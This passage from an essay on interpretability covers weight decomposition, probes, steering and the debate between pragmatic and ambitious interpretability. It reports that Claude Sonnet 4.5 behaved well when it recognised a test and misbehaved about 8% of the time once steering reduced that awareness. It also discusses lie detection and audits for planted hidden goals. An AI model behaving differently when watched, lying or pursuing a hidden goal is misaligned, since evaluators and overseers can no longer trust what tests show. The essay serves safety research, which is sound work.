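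Bushnaq and colleagues repeated their decomposition with half, twice and four times as many pieces available. The number in regular use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000. When they decomposed the MLPs with transcoders instead, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the number available.

The main decomposition had about 10,000 pieces in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at any position in a text. Many had recognisable roles. In the second layer, for example, one piece responds to the word "it" and another to forms of the verb "to be", and together they help the model detect phrases like "it is". The pieces of the matrices that determine where attention goes were spread over several heads. This suggests that attention heads may not be the best parts for explaining what the network does, even though they are part of its design.

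The four conditions also give researchers a reason to reject dividing a transformer into four blocks. The model needs all four blocks for every prompt, which violates the condition that only a few pieces should be needed at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore partly answer Franklin-Hall's question about what counts as a good part, although they note that their answer assumes networks larger than toy models have such mechanisms.

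Their answer to the stop problem is less satisfying. They gave each piece one reading direction and one writing direction partly to make the calculation feasible, and they acknowledge that they have no principled general measure of how simple a piece is. They also traced how strongly the pieces influence one another, but they call their explanations of the model's behaviour incomplete because its output can't be calculated from these influences alone.

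The decomposition is also inexact. When Bushnaq and colleagues kept only the pieces their method identified as needed, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. When they instead randomly ablated the unneeded pieces, the figure rose to 27%.

Researchers are now trying similar methods on larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) decomposes a single matrix in each of three models, the largest of which is Qwen-3-8B, with eight billion parameters. It divides the Qwen matrix into 36,864 pieces, of which about 32 are active at a time.

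### Detecting a known behaviour

Neither philosophy nor the structure of networks has supplied a universal stopping point for reduction, so it makes sense to ask how much detail each purpose requires. Detection can require very little. Suppose a company wants to know when users ask its chatbot for help making weapons. It can collect examples of these requests and harmless ones, then train a probe on the model's activations to tell them apart. The company doesn't need to know whether the probe's direction is a component, what produces it or whether later layers use it.

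A team at Google DeepMind expected decomposition to help with this task, predicting that a probe built from a few sparse autoencoder latents would be easier to interpret and would therefore work better on unfamiliar kinds of text. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, which the team published in late 2025, reports that this prediction was mostly false. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, told 80,000 Hours that he had become a "big convert" to ordinary probes, which he considers simple and boring but effective.

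Probes are limited by the examples used to train and test them. Google DeepMind imagines a lie detector that works only when a model writes something like "I should lie now". It could get a perfect score on a test made of such cases but still miss any lie that the model planned less explicitly.

A probe also requires researchers to know what they are looking for. But Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to find the toxic persona latent without any labels for malice, and the latent then gave early warning of misalignment. This fits Google DeepMind's view that sparse autoencoders are useful for discovering unexpected things. Once researchers know what they want to study, they usually do better by collecting examples of it.

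### Changing a behaviour

To change a behaviour, researchers need to find something that causes it, but they may not need to know how the cause produces it. A driver can slow a car with the brake pedal without knowing what connects the pedal to the wheels.

Google DeepMind's main example is Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well when it noticed one. When Jack Lindsey's team subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. According to Google DeepMind, the best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

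The vector was enough to change the model's behaviour, but the 8% figure is harder to interpret. The steering reduced the model's awareness of being tested but may not have removed it, so the rate might be higher in a model without that awareness. Steering might also have caused some of the misbehaviour as a side effect, a problem that Google DeepMind recognises in work of this kind. To tell whether it did, researchers would need to know what else the vector affects.

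Bushnaq and colleagues compared changing a model based on understanding with changing it through training. They wanted their small model to complete every emoticon as a surprised one, with the letter "o" after the opening colon. They found a piece of the weights that is active on the first character of emoticons but barely or not at all on the same character elsewhere. They then edited this piece by hand so that it wrote strongly in the direction for "o".

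For comparison, they trained LoRAs, small sets of adjustments to one weight matrix, to do the same thing. A LoRA trained on ten examples caused less unwanted change than the edit in the surrounding text, but not across the whole dataset. With 947 examples, the LoRA did better on both measures.

Bushnaq and colleagues chose a behaviour with dedicated pieces, which favoured the hand edit. But they also used one of those pieces to select the LoRA's training examples, so the decomposition helped the LoRA too. They think hand edits may be more useful when suitable examples are hard to obtain, or when someone needs to understand what has changed.

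### Predicting and ruling out

A cause that researchers can manipulate in one setting may matter less in another. Gong and colleagues subtracted their tool-call vector and prevented every tool call in simple coding requests, but only just over a third in long customer-support conversations. To predict this difference, they would have needed to know what else in the model can lead to a tool call, which the vector's coordinates don't show.

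Ruling out a hidden cause is harder still, because a single overlooked component can make the conclusion false. Suppose a model stops giving malicious answers when researchers remove its villain feature. This shows that the feature matters on the prompts they tried, but another component might still produce malicious answers on a different prompt.

An experiment by Bushnaq and colleagues indicates how far current methods are from this kind of completeness. After identifying which pieces of the weights their model needed for each input, they searched for the combination of ablations of the other pieces that would change the model's output most. They measured the change by KL divergence, which is 0 when two models give identical probabilities.

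| Steps of search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 320 steps, the search had found ablations that completely changed the model's predictions. If the other pieces had been irrelevant, the numbers would have stayed near zero. So it would have been wrong to conclude from the list of needed pieces that nothing else could affect the output.

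No ordinary prompt ablates hundreds of carefully chosen pieces at once, so the result is less alarming than it looks. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest requiring a decomposition to survive the ablations that researchers might realistically want to perform, rather than every possible search, since a search can exploit faint interference from parts that normally do nothing. That seems reasonable for someone editing a model, but less so for someone who wants to rule out a cause that nobody has thought of.

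To rule out other causes, researchers need to account for everything that could affect the behaviour, but they don't always need to explain each component down to its weights. If an attention head only copies names, they can rule it out as a source of malice without knowing how it copies them.

It is hard to know that the head does nothing else. Researchers could test a modular-addition network on every possible input, but a language model has far too many possible inputs. They can instead look inside the component and work out what it can do, as Yip and colleagues did when they calculated a limit on an MLP's errors from its weights. This is the best practical reason for going down another level, and it applies only where researchers need a guarantee that testing can't provide.

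### Pragmatic and ambitious interpretability

Researchers disagree about which of these purposes should guide their work. Google DeepMind's team used to aim to reverse-engineer neural networks completely, but now prefers what it calls pragmatic interpretability. It recommends choosing a task related to the safety of advanced AI, trying the simplest methods first, and judging any method by how well it does on the task. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, cites the Sonnet 4.5 experiment as a case where simple steering did better than more complex methods.

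The team's evidence includes its own experience. It spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which it judged by how accurately they reconstructed activations and how few latents they used. The scores improved, but nobody could say how much the improvements mattered. The team learned more by trying the autoencoders on practical tasks, where they often did poorly. It also lists obstacles to complete reverse-engineering, including reconstruction errors that persist, components that compensate for ablated ones, and models that now work over many turns with tools.

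Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defends the other side in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao wants to understand fully how neural networks work, partly because this would make it much easier to find out what is really going on in a model. Gao also expects deep understanding to remain useful as models change. As evidence of progress, Gao points to circuits that have become simpler and more faithful to the network, including those from recent work on circuit sparsity, in which researchers train networks with most of their weights set to zero.

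The dispute is partly about how much reduction interpretability needs. A pragmatic researcher can stop at a probe or a steering vector if it works for the task, even if nobody knows whether it corresponds to a component. Gao wants something closer to the component reading, applied to the whole network. The Google DeepMind team considers this ambitious work one of several approaches worth trying and wants its results judged on practical tasks too. It doesn't claim that Gao's goal is impossible or that everyone should stop pursuing it.

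Bushnaq and colleagues' decomposition is among the best evidence from 2026 for the ambitious side. It covered every layer of a language model and avoided the feature splitting that had made sparse autoencoders look arbitrary. But the model was less than a hundredth the size of Qwen-3-8B, the decomposition lost much of the benefit of training, and researchers' manual edits to the model worked less well than a LoRA trained on enough examples. The pragmatic side has the stronger case for detecting and changing known behaviours.

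The ambitious side has a stronger argument about causes that nobody has thought of, because no one can train a probe for them. Google DeepMind replies that understanding can also be tested as a practical task. In one such test, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to discover it.

Tests like this could provide some reassurance without a complete decomposition. Suppose researchers discover nine out of ten planted goals and never raise a false alarm. If we thought there was a 10% chance that a new model had a hidden goal, and they found nothing, the chance would fall to

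(0.1 × 0.1) / (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9) = 0.01 / 0.91 ≈ 1%

The calculation assumes that goals that arise by accident in training are as easy to find as those researchers plant. If accidental goals are harder to find, the true chance is higher, and we couldn't learn how much higher by planting more goals.
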